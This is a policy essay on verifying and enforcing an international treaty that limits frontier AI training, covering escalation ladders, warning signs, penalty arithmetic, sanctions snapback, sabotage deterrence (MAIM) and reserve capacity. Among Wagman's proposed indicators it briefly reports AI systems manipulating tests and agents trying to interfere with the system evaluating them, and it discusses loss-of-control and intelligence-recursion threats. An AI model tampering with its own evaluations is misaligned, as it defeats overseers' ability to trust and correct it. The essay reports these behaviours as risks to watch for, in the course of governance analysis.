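| 4. Pause on the suspected party's large declared runs | A refused inspection or a second independent sign | In force within 2 days; lapses after 30 days unless renewed |
| 5. Ruling on the facts by a panel | The pause begins | 14 days |
| 6. Suspension of the agreement | The panel finds a violation | Council vote within 7 days |

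If a party misses a deadline, the case moves to the next step, so the party gains nothing by not responding. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for clarification, and the MIRI draft allows five.

The whole ladder takes 37 days. In that time the 100,000 hidden chips would perform about 13 percent of the forbidden run. More importantly, 14 days after the first sign, inspectors have either entered the building or been refused entry. Under the original assumptions, the other state had to reach a confident finding within three and a half months to stop the run, and it did so 18 percent of the time. If it can start the ladder on a first sign, and the sign leads to the right building, the sign can come at any time in the first nine months. Even if first signs came no sooner than confident findings, this longer window would raise the chance of being in time to about 40 percent. This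 assumes that the host lets the inspectors in and stops the run when they find it.

A violator would often refuse an inspection, but refusal is strong evidence of cheating. Suppose that half of all cheats refuse and 2 percent of honest parties do. A refusal after one warning sign then raises the probability of cheating from 39 to 94 percent. If an inspection that would expose a violation four times in five finds nothing, the probability instead falls from 39 to 11 percent. The parties can then drop the case, having caused an innocent state little more than two weeks of inconvenience.

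### Choosing the warning signs

Triggers differ in how soon they can start a response and in how often they catch innocent behaviour.

| Trigger | Earliest appearance in the illustrative case | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Capability seen in a released model | After month 9.5, if the violator releases the model at all | A developer reached it legally with better methods |
| Unexplained power load | First weeks of the run | A factory, cryptocurrency mining, late paperwork |
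| Missing batch of chips | Before the run starts | Theft, bankruptcy, smuggling by a private firm |
| Refused inspection | Two weeks after another sign | Military or commercial secrets at the site |

Capability triggers are the most familiar kind because AI companies already use them. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes *if-then commitments*, in which a developer promises stronger safeguards if its models reach a *tripwire*, a capability that could cause a catastrophe. By the end of 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks of this kind. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* proposed adding early-warning thresholds below the red lines. Both ideas suit a developer that can test its own models throughout training.

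Rival states can't do that. The same problem affects Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal under which states would deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening sabotage. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* objects that the red lines are unclear and that nobody can monitor them, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that watching a rival's progress is harder than the proposal assumes. A released model is easy to observe, but in the illustrative case it cannot appear until the forbidden run is over. A response that started on the day of release would take effect six months later.

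Power loads and missing chips appear early enough to leave time for mistakes and second looks. Procedural breaches, such as a late declaration or a refused inspection, are also easy to prove. A government can show that inspectors did not get into a building by the deadline without revealing a spy. The MIRI draft goes further and presumes that any unauthorised AI development above its limits is aimed at superintelligence, so an accuser has to prove only the development. Without such a rule, a government can be sure of the facts and still hesitate over the purpose, as the United States did with the Syrian reactor.

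The main objection is that these triggers punish innocent behaviour. A country may refuse an inspection because the building holds its codebreakers, or lose track of chips because a company kept poor records. The political scientist Nancy Gallagher argues in *Verification and advanced co-operative security* (2002) that parties disclose more when they do not fear false accusations or penalties for honest mistakes. Her system would handle doubts first through clarification and technical help, and keep adversarial tools for deliberate and egregious violations. It would also include finding out why a breach happened, since a careless state and a dishonest one need different treatment.

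Her proposal assumes that most parties share the agreement's goals and have little wish to attack each other, which is optimistic for the United States and China. But the lower steps of the ladder follow her advice closely. A missing batch of chips leads to questions, which the state can settle by finding the chips. The objection has more force against step 4, since a pause costs money whether or not the party is guilty. Exempting secret sites would help honest parties only by making a refusal weaker evidence of cheating. If 10 percent of honest parties refused inspections instead of 2 percent, a refusal after one sign would raise the probability of cheating to only 76 percent. The parties could instead agree in advance on how inspectors will enter military sites, for example with equipment covered and screens switched off, and count only the refusal of those terms as a breach.

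### Wagman's warning signs and brakes

Shlomit Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, makes the most recent proposal for early triggers in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026). She argues that the two countries need to agree only on which catastrophes to avoid, and would negotiate when to brake rather than how fast AI should advance. When agreed indicators show that a dangerous capability is approaching faster than safeguards can keep up, specified development steps would slow or pause before anyone reaches that capability. She considers perfect verification impossible and aims to make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that complying is the rational choice.

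Her suggested indicators are rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, increasingly sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, sharp advances towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities, unusual increases in computing, and practices that make it harder for humans to see what AI systems are doing.

These indicators solve the timing problem inside declared laboratories, where inspectors or resident evaluators could see them. A rival outside could observe only the increase in computing, and a covert project would report none of them. Wagman acknowledges that evaluators inside companies do not resolve the problem between states. The indicators also need numerical thresholds. "Rapid growth" in automated research could mean a doubling in a year or in a month, and a government under pressure to keep up would choose the looser reading. One indicator may already have appeared.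 Wagman mentions an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, an AI company, in which AI agents tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. If the parties worded that trigger loosely, it would already be met when they signed the agreement.

Adding indicators also adds false alarms. If five independent indicators each have a 5 percent chance of appearing in an honest country in a given year, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years is 92 percent. The parties could make each indicator stricter, or hold talks when one appears and require two or three for a pause.

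### Automatic and discretionary triggers

An automatic trigger starts a response as soon as its condition is met. A discretionary one leaves the decision to officials, and those who don't want to respond can decline to find that the condition has been met. American law on nuclear proliferation has tried both. A discretionary trigger enacted in 1985 cut off most aid to Pakistan unless the president certified each year that the country had no nuclear device. Presidents Reagan and Bush did so every year through 1989, while Pakistan's nuclear programme advanced and the United States needed its help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. Bush stopped in 1990, after those forces had left.

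An automatic response is quick, but it is hard to sustain if the government that has to carry it out never wanted it. When India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, a 1994 law left the U.S. president almost no choice but to impose sanctions, and both countries were under them within weeks. The threat of sanctions had not stopped either country from testing, and by October Congress had voted to let the president waive many of them.

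Automatic triggers also make false alarms more dangerous. If one sign automatically suspended the illustrative agreement, there would be a 64 percent chance of a false alarm suspending it within ten years, even if both states were honest. A violator could also study the exact condition and stay just short of it. These risks favor automating the first three steps of the ladder, where mistakes do little harm, and requiring a decision before suspension.

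Voting rules can also block inspections. Under the MIRI draft, a majority of the council must approve each challenge inspection, so a suspected state can avoid one by persuading enough members to abstain or vote against it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Yet no party requested one in the convention's first quarter-century, apparently because accusing another government was a bigger obstacle than winning the vote. The MIRI draft partly avoids this problem by letting the council propose inspections based on the inspectorate's own analysis, so no state has to make the accusation. An agreement could go further and require the inspectorate to request an inspection whenever a listed warning sign stays unexplained.

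### Three inspections or seven

The parties still have to decide how much checking is enough, and the 1963 dispute over nuclear test inspections shows how that decision can go wrong. Inspectors would have visited the sites of tremors that instruments could not identify. According to the American negotiator Arthur Dean (1963), in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, the United States wanted one inspection for every five of these tremors. Soviet scientists had estimated no more than 60 a year, which meant 12 inspections. American scientists thought there were many more, so the United States would ask for up to 20.

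By early 1963 the United States had reduced its demand to seven inspections a year. If inspectors had picked at random from 60 tremors, three inspections would have had a 5 percent chance of reaching the site of a single illegal test, and seven a 12 percent chance. If there had been five illegal tests in a year, the chances of reaching at least one would have been 23 and 47 percent. The real chances were higher, because inspectors would have chosen the most suspicious tremors. Seven inspections were meaningfully better than three, but no one could calculate whether a 23 percent chance was enough to deter the Soviet Union.

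A misunderstanding made compromise harder. In late 1962 Dean discussed the number of inspections with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, without an interpreter. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that the Soviet side came away believing that the United States would accept two to four, while Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten. Wittner recounts in *Norman Cousins and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963* that Khrushchev persuaded the rest of the Soviet leadership to accept two or three, and felt betrayed when Kennedy asked for more. Burr and Montford (2003) write in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* that Kennedy would have considered six or even five if the two sides could agree on how inspections would work. Khrushchev had another reason to refuse: inspectors, he later wrote, would have found the Soviet Union "in a relatively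 weak position". He withdrew the offer in July 1963.

Dean also pointed out a flaw in small quotas. A side with three inspections a year would hesitate to use them all, because it would always need to keep some in reserve, so in practice it would have one. The MIRI draft's limit of 20 challenge inspections a year in each country is less restrictive, but a violator could use up the quota by creating empty but suspicious-looking sites. One remedy is a quota covering several years, an idea that Kennedy and the British prime minister Harold Macmillan raised in an April 1963 letter to Khrushchev, published in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State* (1963). Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* reported the figure as 30 over seven years. That averages just over four a year, but the inspecting side could have used ten in a suspicious year.

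In *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, Gallagher (1990) concludes from the test-ban talks that what counts as adequate verification is always a political judgement. She found that governments agreed on verification when the key players at home and abroad wanted an accord and thought the checks would not cost too much. Players who opposed an accord made the technical difficulties worse to block it. Daley gives an example from Gallagher's history. A state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. The method was real, but opponents of a ban assumed the easiest conditions for cheating and treated any remaining chance of it as disqualifying. *The politics of verification* (1993), an article on later negotiations, similarly found that opponents misrepresented the uncertainties of American monitoring as a fatal flaw.

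Some doubts were raised in good faith. Burr and Montford note that new American data in the late 1950s suggested that underground tests were much harder to tell from earthquakes than scientists had thought. The data turned out to be wrong, but officials at the time had grounds for asking for more inspections. Daley expects that in AI, too, some challenges will expose real defects and others will be attempts to kill the agreement.

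The parties can limit the damage by writing down the risk they accept before they argue about numbers. The illustrative agreement might require its inspections to have at least a 40 percent chance of catching a run of 10^27 FLOP on 100,000 hidden chips before it finishes. Anyone who later objected that a smaller run could escape would be proposing a stricter standard and would have to defend its cost. A 40 percent standard would be hard to sell to a legislature, but an agreement that promised certainty would be easier to attack later.

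### Secret evidence and who should judge it

Intelligence agencies may provide the earliest signs of a violation but often cannot publish them. Publishing a photograph or intercepted message can show the violator how it was caught, and the agency can then lose its source. The United States did not publicly name Russia's 9M729 missile until more than three years after formally finding a violation. Public evidence can also fail to convince. In February 2003 the United States presented intelligence on Iraqi weapons to the UN Security Council, and much of it proved wrong. After that, other governments had good reason to ask for more than an ally's word.

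The ladder reduces this problem because secret evidence can trigger a minor step without justifying a severe one. A government would tell the inspectorate where to look, and the inspectors would gather their own evidence, which they could show to everyone. In 1993 the IAEA's board saw American satellite photographs of North Korean sites in a closed meeting before it demanded a special inspection. The violator might still work out the source from which building the inspectors visit, so they should mix such visits with random ones.

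Someone then has to rule on disputed evidence. If the accusing state is the judge, few others will believe it. A joint commission of the two rivals will usually split, and a larger council can reach a decision, but its members vote with their allies. Daley suggests a panel with security clearances, or one that both sides trust. The panel would keep the methods secret but publish its conclusions and range of uncertainty. He concedes that this fails if the parties do not trust the panel.

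For the illustrative agreement, the two states could set up a panel before any dispute arises, with each naming two members and both jointly choosing three from other countries. The panel would answer only factual questions, such as whether a building held undeclared chips, and the agreement would already specify what follows from each answer. Members would vote in secret so that governments could not punish them for their votes. If the panel did not rule within 14 days, inspections would continue and the pause would stay in force for the rest of its 30 days, but the agreement would survive.

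No panel can stop a state from acting alone. The MIRI draft allows any party with "credible evidence" of forbidden development to take protective action as a last resort, including sabotage and military strikes, without waiting for the council to rule. Another party can complain afterwards that the action was a misuse. The drafters chose this because they consider superintelligence a threat to everyone. However, a frightened government could act on one ambiguous sign, when the accused party is probably innocent. The agreement could require a state to request a challenge inspection before using force, unless it can show that the forbidden system would be finished before inspectors arrived.

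## Preparing responses that work late

After a panel rules that a party cheated, another party still has to respond. In the illustrative agreement, the ruling may come after the forbidden run has ended. A response is therefore worth preparing if it would still achieve something a year late, or if it would deter a government from cheating.

### How large a late penalty must be

Suppose cheating gives a state an advantage worth *g* a year until someone discovers it. Discovery comes at a constant rate of *h* a year, as in the simple model of discovery, and costs the state a penalty *P*. In a typical year the state gains *g* and expects to lose *h* times *P*, so cheating pays when:

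g > hP

The average lag is 1/*h* years, so to deter a violation, the penalty must exceed the yearly gain multiplied by the average lag. A median lag of 12 months means an average of 17 months, so the penalty must exceed 1.4 years of gains. If the median is six years, as in the seven historical violations, the penalty must exceed 8.7 years of gains.

This formula fits a violation that pays a little at a time, such as keeping more chips than a cap allows. A secret training run pays almost everything at the end. Let *W* be the value of finishing it unseen and *T* the time it takes. The state finishes unseen with probability e^(−hT) and otherwise pays the penalty, so the penalty deters it when:

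P > W ÷ (e^(hT) − 1)

With 100,000 hidden chips the run takes nine and a half months, and the penalty has to exceed 1.37*W*. With 10,000 chips and methods that improve threefold a year, the project takes nearly 35 months, including the wait for better methods, and a penalty of 0.16*W* is enough.

Both results assume that a run stops as soon as it is discovered. If the response takes six months, a state caught in month five is penalized but still finishes the run. The penalty also depends on whether the other party can still impose it after the run is over.

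| What follows discovery | Penalty needed, 100,000 hidden chips | Penalty needed, 10,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| The run stops at once; a state that finishes unseen never pays | 1.37W | 0.16W |
| The run stops after six months; a state that finishes unseen never pays | 1.94W | 0.22W |
| The run stops after six months; the state pays however late the discovery | 0.82W | 0.19W |

With 100,000 chips, a penalty that can still be imposed after a very late discovery can be less than half the size of one that lapses when the run ends. The agreement should therefore set no time limit on penalties. The penalty actually needed is somewhat higher than 0.82*W*, because some violations are never discovered and governments worry less about distant consequences.

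The figures for 10,000 chips again assume that the agreement bans hidden chips and that a small stock is as easy to find as a large one. If the median lag for the small stock is 36 months, the lowest requirement, 0.16*W*, rises to 1.06*W*.

The threat of losing trade might deter a state from seeking a modest military advantage. But if finishing first brings lasting dominance, other states cannot impose a loss of similar size, and the dominant state could resist any penalty they tried. Designers then cannot rely on penalties and have to make the project slower, easier to detect or less valuable.

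### Cooperation when evidence arrives late

Economists study lasting cooperation between rivals with *repeated games*, in which the same players face the same choice repeatedly. The central results, called folk theorems, show that players who care enough about the future can sustain cooperation, because anyone who cheats now loses the benefits of cooperation later. Most of these theorems assume that evidence about each move arrives immediately. *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) shows that cooperation can survive even when that evidence arrives late.

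In the simplest case, lags never exceed a known number of periods, *K*, and the players divide the game into *K* + 1 threads. With monthly moves and a lag of at most 12 months, one thread consists of months 1, 14, 27 and so on, and the next of months 2, 15, 28 and so on. A player choosing a move in month 14 considers only earlier months in the same thread, and by then all the evidence about month 1 has arrived. Each thread is therefore a game without a lag, except that its moves are 13 months apart. Players can sustain any outcome that patient players could sustain without lags, if they are even more patient.

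A standard example shows how much more governments must value the future when detection is slow. Two states each receive 2 points a month if both comply and 1 if both cheat, and a state that cheats alone receives 3. Without a lag, the threat of permanent mutual cheating keeps both in compliance if each values next month at least half as much as this month. With a 12-month lag, a payoff 13 months away must be worth at least half of one today, so a government must value next year at least 53 percent as much as this year. With a six-year lag the figure is 89 percent, which is demanding for a government that expects to lose office soon.

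Fudenberg and colleagues also allow lags with no upper limit and evidence that occasionally never arrives. The players then wait until everyone has probably seen the evidence before they react. The proofs cover two players whose evidence is nearly always accurate when it comes, and larger groups whose members can talk to each other every period. The evidence is always dated, so players know which month it concerns. Sealed, dated training records would give the parties to an AI agreement the same information.

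This helps with duties that parties could breach a little each month, such as reporting chips or staying under a cap. It helps much less against a decisive secret training run. The theorems assume that the game continues on the same terms after someone cheats, so the others can still respond by withholding cooperation. They also assume that waiting does no harm, but a training run may finish while a government waits for all the evidence about it.

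### How hidden progress can lead to war

In 2014 the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro modelled two rival states, one that can invest in weapons that would shift the balance of power and one that can attack first to prevent the shift. If the investment is visible, the threat of attack deters it and the two stay at peace. If the first state can hide the investment, it may try to finish the weapon before its rival finds out, and the rival, knowing this, may attack without conclusive evidence. Debs and Monteiro also found that the more effective such attacks are, the more likely they are to hit states that were not arming. Their main illustration is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

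The warning-sign figures used for triggers illustrate the danger. Suppose that a rival's secret system would do a state 100 units of harm, and that an attack certain to prevent it would do the state 20 units of harm, whether or not the rival is guilty. The state then prefers to attack if it thinks the chance of a secret project is above 20 percent. A single warning sign raises its estimate from 5 percent to 39 percent, so it attacks, and in about six cases out of ten the rival is honest. If attacking would do the state 50 units of harm, one sign is not enough to make it attack.

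A long lag also keeps honest states under suspicion. If a government is 20 percent sure that its rival is cheating, a year without a discovery lowers that to 11 percent when the median lag is 12 months, but only to 18 percent when the median is six years. A rival that wants to avoid attack therefore has its own reason to accept inspections that shorten the lag.

### Sanctions that return by default

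The 2015 Iran deal included a penalty that could be imposed late, called the *snapback*. Any participating state could report a serious breach to the UN Security Council, and the UN sanctions that the deal had lifted would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that decision, so Russia and China could not protect Iran with their own vetoes.

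Iran began exceeding the nuclear deal's limits in mid-2019, a year after the United States left. Inspectors reported the breaches promptly, so the detection lag was short. France, Britain and Germany then spent six years trying to rescue the deal, while Iran built up more than 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten bombs after further enrichment. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025. The three European governments used the snapback procedure on 28 August, and the sanctions returned a month later. They acted then partly because the snapback was due to expire in October.

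The legal step took 30 days, but enforcement was much slower. The restored sanctions provided for a panel of experts to report violations, but the Council could appoint its members only by consensus, and it appointed nobody for a year (Nichols 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, arguing that all UN measures against Iran had ended under the deal. Eleven members had voted for the extension. The dispute also disrupted the Council's other work. In August, members still had not agreed on who would lead the Council's committees for the year (Massoud 2026, *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*). When the IAEA referred Iran to the Council in September, for the first time in 20 years, the committee responsible for the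 sanctions was not functioning (Kossaify 2026, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*).

The snapback also complicated a settlement. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in late February 2026, and Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum on 14 June that opened 60 days of talks. Arab News' *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal* (2026) explains that Iran wanted economic relief, which legally required action by a divided Security Council. A penalty that returns automatically but needs a vote to remove gives the violator less reason to comply again.

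The Council could not punish the United States or China, because each has a veto, so in the illustrative agreement each state would need its own snapback. Its legislature could pass a law at signing that ends its concessions to the other side 30 days after the panel finds a violation, unless the legislature votes to keep them. The parties should also appoint the monitoring staff at signing, for terms that continue until both sides agree on successors, so neither can stop enforcement by refusing to fill posts.

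### Trade and benefits held back

Trade restrictions can still work long after a violation, because a violator with a finished model still needs imports. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) want the United States to threaten to throttle trade earlier, to obtain an agreement to slow AI development. They argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington must be ready to use the threat to get a mutual one.

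The same threat could serve as the penalty for a breach after both sides sign. But the premise about second place matters as much for deterrence as for the signing. A state that thinks an agreement locks it into an inferior position will value a secret run highly, and the penalty needed to deter it rises in proportion. Terms the weaker party considers fair lower *W* and make every penalty more effective.

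The recent record suggests that governments are reluctant to carry out trade threats. In 2025 the United States and China quickly imposed new restrictions on each other, then negotiated to remove them. CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) reports that by the end of the year the Trump administration was holding back export controls and sanctions that would have responded to Chinese cyberespionage, because it feared upsetting the truce. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes a choice between a transactional approach to China and firm enforcement of controls on chips and compute, and considers a middle path more likely. Beijing would have good reason to doubt that Washington would cut off trade over a disputed data center.

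Chip restrictions are less effective when they come late, but they still limit how many copies of a finished model a violator can run and how quickly it can train the next one. The violator's legal chips also wear out, so the restrictions constrain it more each year they last.

Governments avoid the problem of reluctance if they hold back benefits in advance. If a party earns benefits worth *b* a year and receives them only after *D* years, a violator forfeits *bD* on discovery, and nobody has to organise a new punishment. Holding benefits back deters a steady violation when:

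D > (g ÷ b) × average lag

Under the illustrative agreement, a 17-month delay is enough if the benefits are worth as much as the gains from cheating, and nine months is enough if they are worth twice as much. The benefits might be chip shipments, access to the most capable permitted models, or shares of a joint fund. A new member has nothing to forfeit at first, so each party could pay a deposit at signing. The method works less well when the prize is large. If *W* equals ten years of benefits, the parties would have to hold back nearly 14 years' worth to reach 1.37*W*.

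A party that must wait for its benefits needs to trust that they will arrive. Iran complied with the 2015 nuclear deal until the United States left it and restored its own sanctions. In 2023, about $6 billion of Iranian oil money moved to banks in Qatar as part of a prisoner exchange. After Hamas attacked Israel that October, the United States and Qatar agreed to deny Iran access to the money, for reasons unrelated to nuclear compliance. A custodian for an AI agreement would need written rules that let it withhold payment only after a finding by the panel.

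Each side also wants the other to go first. AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the head of the IAEA indicated that inspectors would visit Iran's enrichment sites under the interim arrangement, while Tehran insisted they could come only after a final deal. Exchanging concessions in small steps reduces this problem. For instance, the parties could release a quarter of the withheld chips when inspectors finish counting the declared stock, and the rest as older training records pass their checks.

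### Reserve capacity to catch up

If a state cannot stop a violation, it may be able to offset the violation by building the same capability quickly. The Soviet Union ended a three-year pause in nuclear testing on 1 September 1961. The United States tested underground two weeks later but did not resume tests in the atmosphere until April 1962, partly because it had let its preparations lapse. When the Senate considered the 1963 test ban, the American military chiefs asked for safeguards that included keeping the facilities needed to resume atmospheric tests promptly. Kennedy agreed, and the United States kept aircraft and a Pacific base on standby for years.

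An AI reserve would consist of chips, trained staff and a tested plan for a large training run. The number of chips determines how late the state can begin:

| Time to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP | H100e needed |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 160,000 |
| 3 months | 320,000 |
| 1 month | 950,000 |

A state with 2 million declared H100e could run existing models on all its chips until the panel's finding, then switch some to training. Large training runs often fail at first, so it would need to rehearse the switch. It would also need to keep its researchers employed on permitted work.

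The chips, staff and plan for such a reserve are also what a state would need for an open breakout. To its rival, a reserve that can answer a violation in a month could also complete a forbidden training run in a month. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, calls reinforcing data centres against attack extremely expensive and unwise, and warns that even rumours of it could make rivals fear a bid for dominance. Rumours of a secret training reserve would probably alarm them more.

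The parties can make reserves less threatening by declaring them, keeping them equal and building in a delay that inspectors can see. For example, each state could keep 320,000 H100e in small groups without fast links between them, and store the cables and switches in a warehouse that both sides guard. If rewiring took two months, the reserve could match a violator five months after a finding, within the illustrative agreement's six-month response time. A state misusing its reserve would have to open the warehouse first, so its rival could start rewiring the same week and finish at about the same time, and neither would gain much by breaking out.

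A longer delay gives more warning of breakout but makes the reserve slower to answer a real violation. A state could secretly shorten the delay by stockpiling spare cables, so inspectors would have to track those as well.

Catching up works only against some dangers. If a state mainly fears that its rival will dominate it, having an equal system restores the balance. If the state fears that the rival's system will help terrorists make a disease, or that nobody can control it, a second system doubles the number of places where things can go wrong. MIRI's supporters want a halt because they fear that nobody could control such a system, so a reserve would undermine the purpose of their treaty.

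### Defences against the capability itself

Defences protect a state even from a violation that nobody ever finds. If a government fears that a secret model could help attackers break into power grids, it can fix the grids' software before any such model exists. If it fears engineered diseases, it can stockpile protective equipment, monitor sewage for new pathogens, and require companies that make DNA to check customers' orders. It can take these steps without evidence against anyone or a council vote.

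In the formula for deterrence, defences reduce *W* instead of raising *P*. Defences that halve the value of a secret model also halve the penalty needed to deter a state from building one. They also work against violators that penalties cannot deter, such as a criminal group with no trade to lose.

Responses that work late have to be ready in advance. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and regulators first authorised a fully tested vaccine that December. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to cut the interval to 100 days. Against a pathogen designed with a secret AI model, even 100 days would be a long wait, so masks, clean air and early detection would have to protect people during the first months.

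Defences are least useful when the capability is general, because a system that outperforms human researchers in every field could look for whatever weakness remains. Some defences also alarm rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty because each relied on its ability to strike the other. Vaccines and software repairs do not raise that problem, but shields around data centres would if the rival relied on being able to destroy them.

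### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect great powers to use sabotage with or without an agreement. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to disable the project, and this prospect would deter each state from trying. The rivals would begin with espionage and covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run, and proceed if necessary to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres.

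*Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends ways to keep this deterrence stable. States would make clear in advance which actions lead to which responses, and build large data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would keep AI chips away from extremists, who might not respond to threats. They would let rivals see enough to tell a dangerous project from ordinary AI services, much as the Open Skies Treaty let states fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory.

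Critics doubt that governments could see enough of a rival's progress in time. According to the critique in AI Frontiers, the visible signs, chips and data centres, can lead to both false alarms and missed threats. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a superintelligence project. It might also miss a better training method, as many American officials failed to anticipate the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Progress may come in bursts too short to observe, and the spying that MAIM relies on could itself provoke a crisis. Each government, knowing that the other might attack on poor information, might attack first.

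MIRI doubts that sabotage could stop a determined state from making progress. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* adds that states may be unable to tell who sabotaged them, and that MAIM lacks features that made nuclear deterrence effective. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence can slow AI development but not stop it permanently, because better methods and distributed training will eventually make big data centres unnecessary. It also warns that better surveillance might make covert sabotage infeasible, which would leave missiles as the remaining threat and raise the risk of nuclear war.

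Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. Without agreed steps and inspections, they expect frightened states to attack earlier and on worse information. They reject the comparison with nuclear retaliation because sabotage comes before the weapon exists, so the threat works even if the victim never learns who carried it out.

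*Superintelligence Strategy* names one line that states should not cross, an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems develop their successors entirely by themselves. It argues that most projections allow months to years between that point and superintelligence, which would be enough time to intervene. Other lines could stay vague, since American generals have deterred large cyberattacks on critical infrastructure without saying exactly what would provoke a nuclear response. If a rival continues anyway, protecting its project would use up resources that it could otherwise spend on research.

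The reply is persuasive about visible projects. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that the leading data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, and recent events support their view that such sites are vulnerable. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) recounts how Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East on 1 March, interrupting power and setting off fire-suppression systems, whose water did further damage. An attacker can take a large cluster offline by disabling its cooling or transformers, and costly protection may not withstand swarms of cheap drones.

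A covert project is a harder target. Under the simple model with a 12-month median lag, the other state's chance of acting in time varies widely across the range "months to years". If the recursion takes 24 months and sabotage needs one month to take effect, the chance is 74 percent. If the recursion takes six months, it is 25 percent. MAIM would therefore work better against open breakout, when a state misuses declared data centres, than against the hidden chips in the illustrative agreement.

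### What a finished model does to the case for attack

Force is attractive mainly because it is quick. If the other state could destroy the hidden data centre within two weeks of a confident finding, its chance of stopping the 100,000-chip run would rise from 18 to about 40 percent. The ladder of steps gives about the same chance when the host admits inspectors, so force adds most when the host refuses them.

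That advantage disappears when the run ends. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a portable drive, and an ordinary fast internet connection can copy it in a little over two hours. Israel could destroy the reactor at Al Kibar because Syria had only one, but an attack on a data centre does not destroy copies of the model stored elsewhere.

A late attack can still limit what the violator does with the model. Holding a trillion-byte model in memory takes about 16 H100s, so 100,000 chips could run some 6,000 copies at once. If 1,000 chips survived, the violator could run about 60. That reduction would matter a great deal if the danger came from a huge AI workforce, but very little if one copy could explain how to make a weapon. Losing the chips would also delay the next large training run, but perhaps not further improvement of the existing model. *AI Governance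 to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that if a little more training can make an existing model dangerous, states may get little notice and find that training very difficult to prevent.

The end of the run therefore acts as a deadline for anyone considering force. A government that expects an attack to be useless in month ten is under pressure to order one in month five, when it may have only one ambiguous sign of a violation. Debs and Monteiro's model predicts mistaken wars under these conditions. The parties can relieve some of the pressure by preparing responses that still work after the run ends, such as defences, withheld benefits and a reserve.

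Attacks can also lengthen the next detection lag. Iran has not let inspectors into the sites bombed in June 2025 since the attack, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. For *Veterans Of Iran Talks Say Verification Will Be 'Heavy Slog'*, Furlong interviewed former officials who expect that accounting for the uranium after this gap will be long and difficult. Iran also refuses to send that uranium abroad under any deal with the United States, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. The bombing damaged buildings but left outsiders less sure of what remained. After an attack on an AI project, outsiders would face the same problem with model files, which are much easier to hide than uranium.

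### A supervised project for comparison

The right response therefore depends on how far the violator has got when the other party finds out. Suppose inspectors discover a two-year-old project. If it had 100,000 chips, it could have passed 10^27 FLOP long ago, and the parties should assume that copies exist. If it had 10,000 and followed the best schedule, it has just finished waiting for better methods and is about to start its run, which inspectors could still stop by seizing the chips.

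That arithmetic does not cover systems that nobody has built. For those, the parties could use the supervised shadow project that critics of MIRI's treaty suggested. Equipping it with 10,000 H100s would cost about $300 million, far less than a mistaken war. When inspectors found a covert project, they could use its age and size to find the shadow project's results at the same stage. The results would also show whether the agreement's limits still left a positive margin.

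The MIRI researcher who discussed the idea saw a contradiction in it, besides the danger of the project itself. If international supervision could make superintelligence safe to develop, a halt would be unnecessary, but MIRI thinks even supervised development carries too high a risk that humans lose control. The researcher also thought that not knowing about covert projects would become a more serious problem over the decades of the agreement, and left the decision to the negotiators.

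A more limited project would avoid much of the danger. It could train models well below the forbidden level, measure how quickly the compute needed for a fixed, safe task fell, and extrapolate to larger models. The estimate would miss a breakthrough that appears only at larger scale, so the parties would have to add a safety factor. The project's staff might also be better or worse than a covert team, so one project would be only a rough guide to how fast that team could progress.

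The results would need strong protection. A published finding that 10,000 chips are enough for a covert project would encourage cheating, and a stolen description of a new method would help cheaters. Scientists from both states could run the project together in a guarded facility and give governments only the estimated date by which a covert project of each size could finish. Those scientists would also know more than anyone else about restarting large-scale training, so they would be well suited to form the core of a reserve. Joint management would keep each state from mistaking the other's measuring project for preparation to break out.
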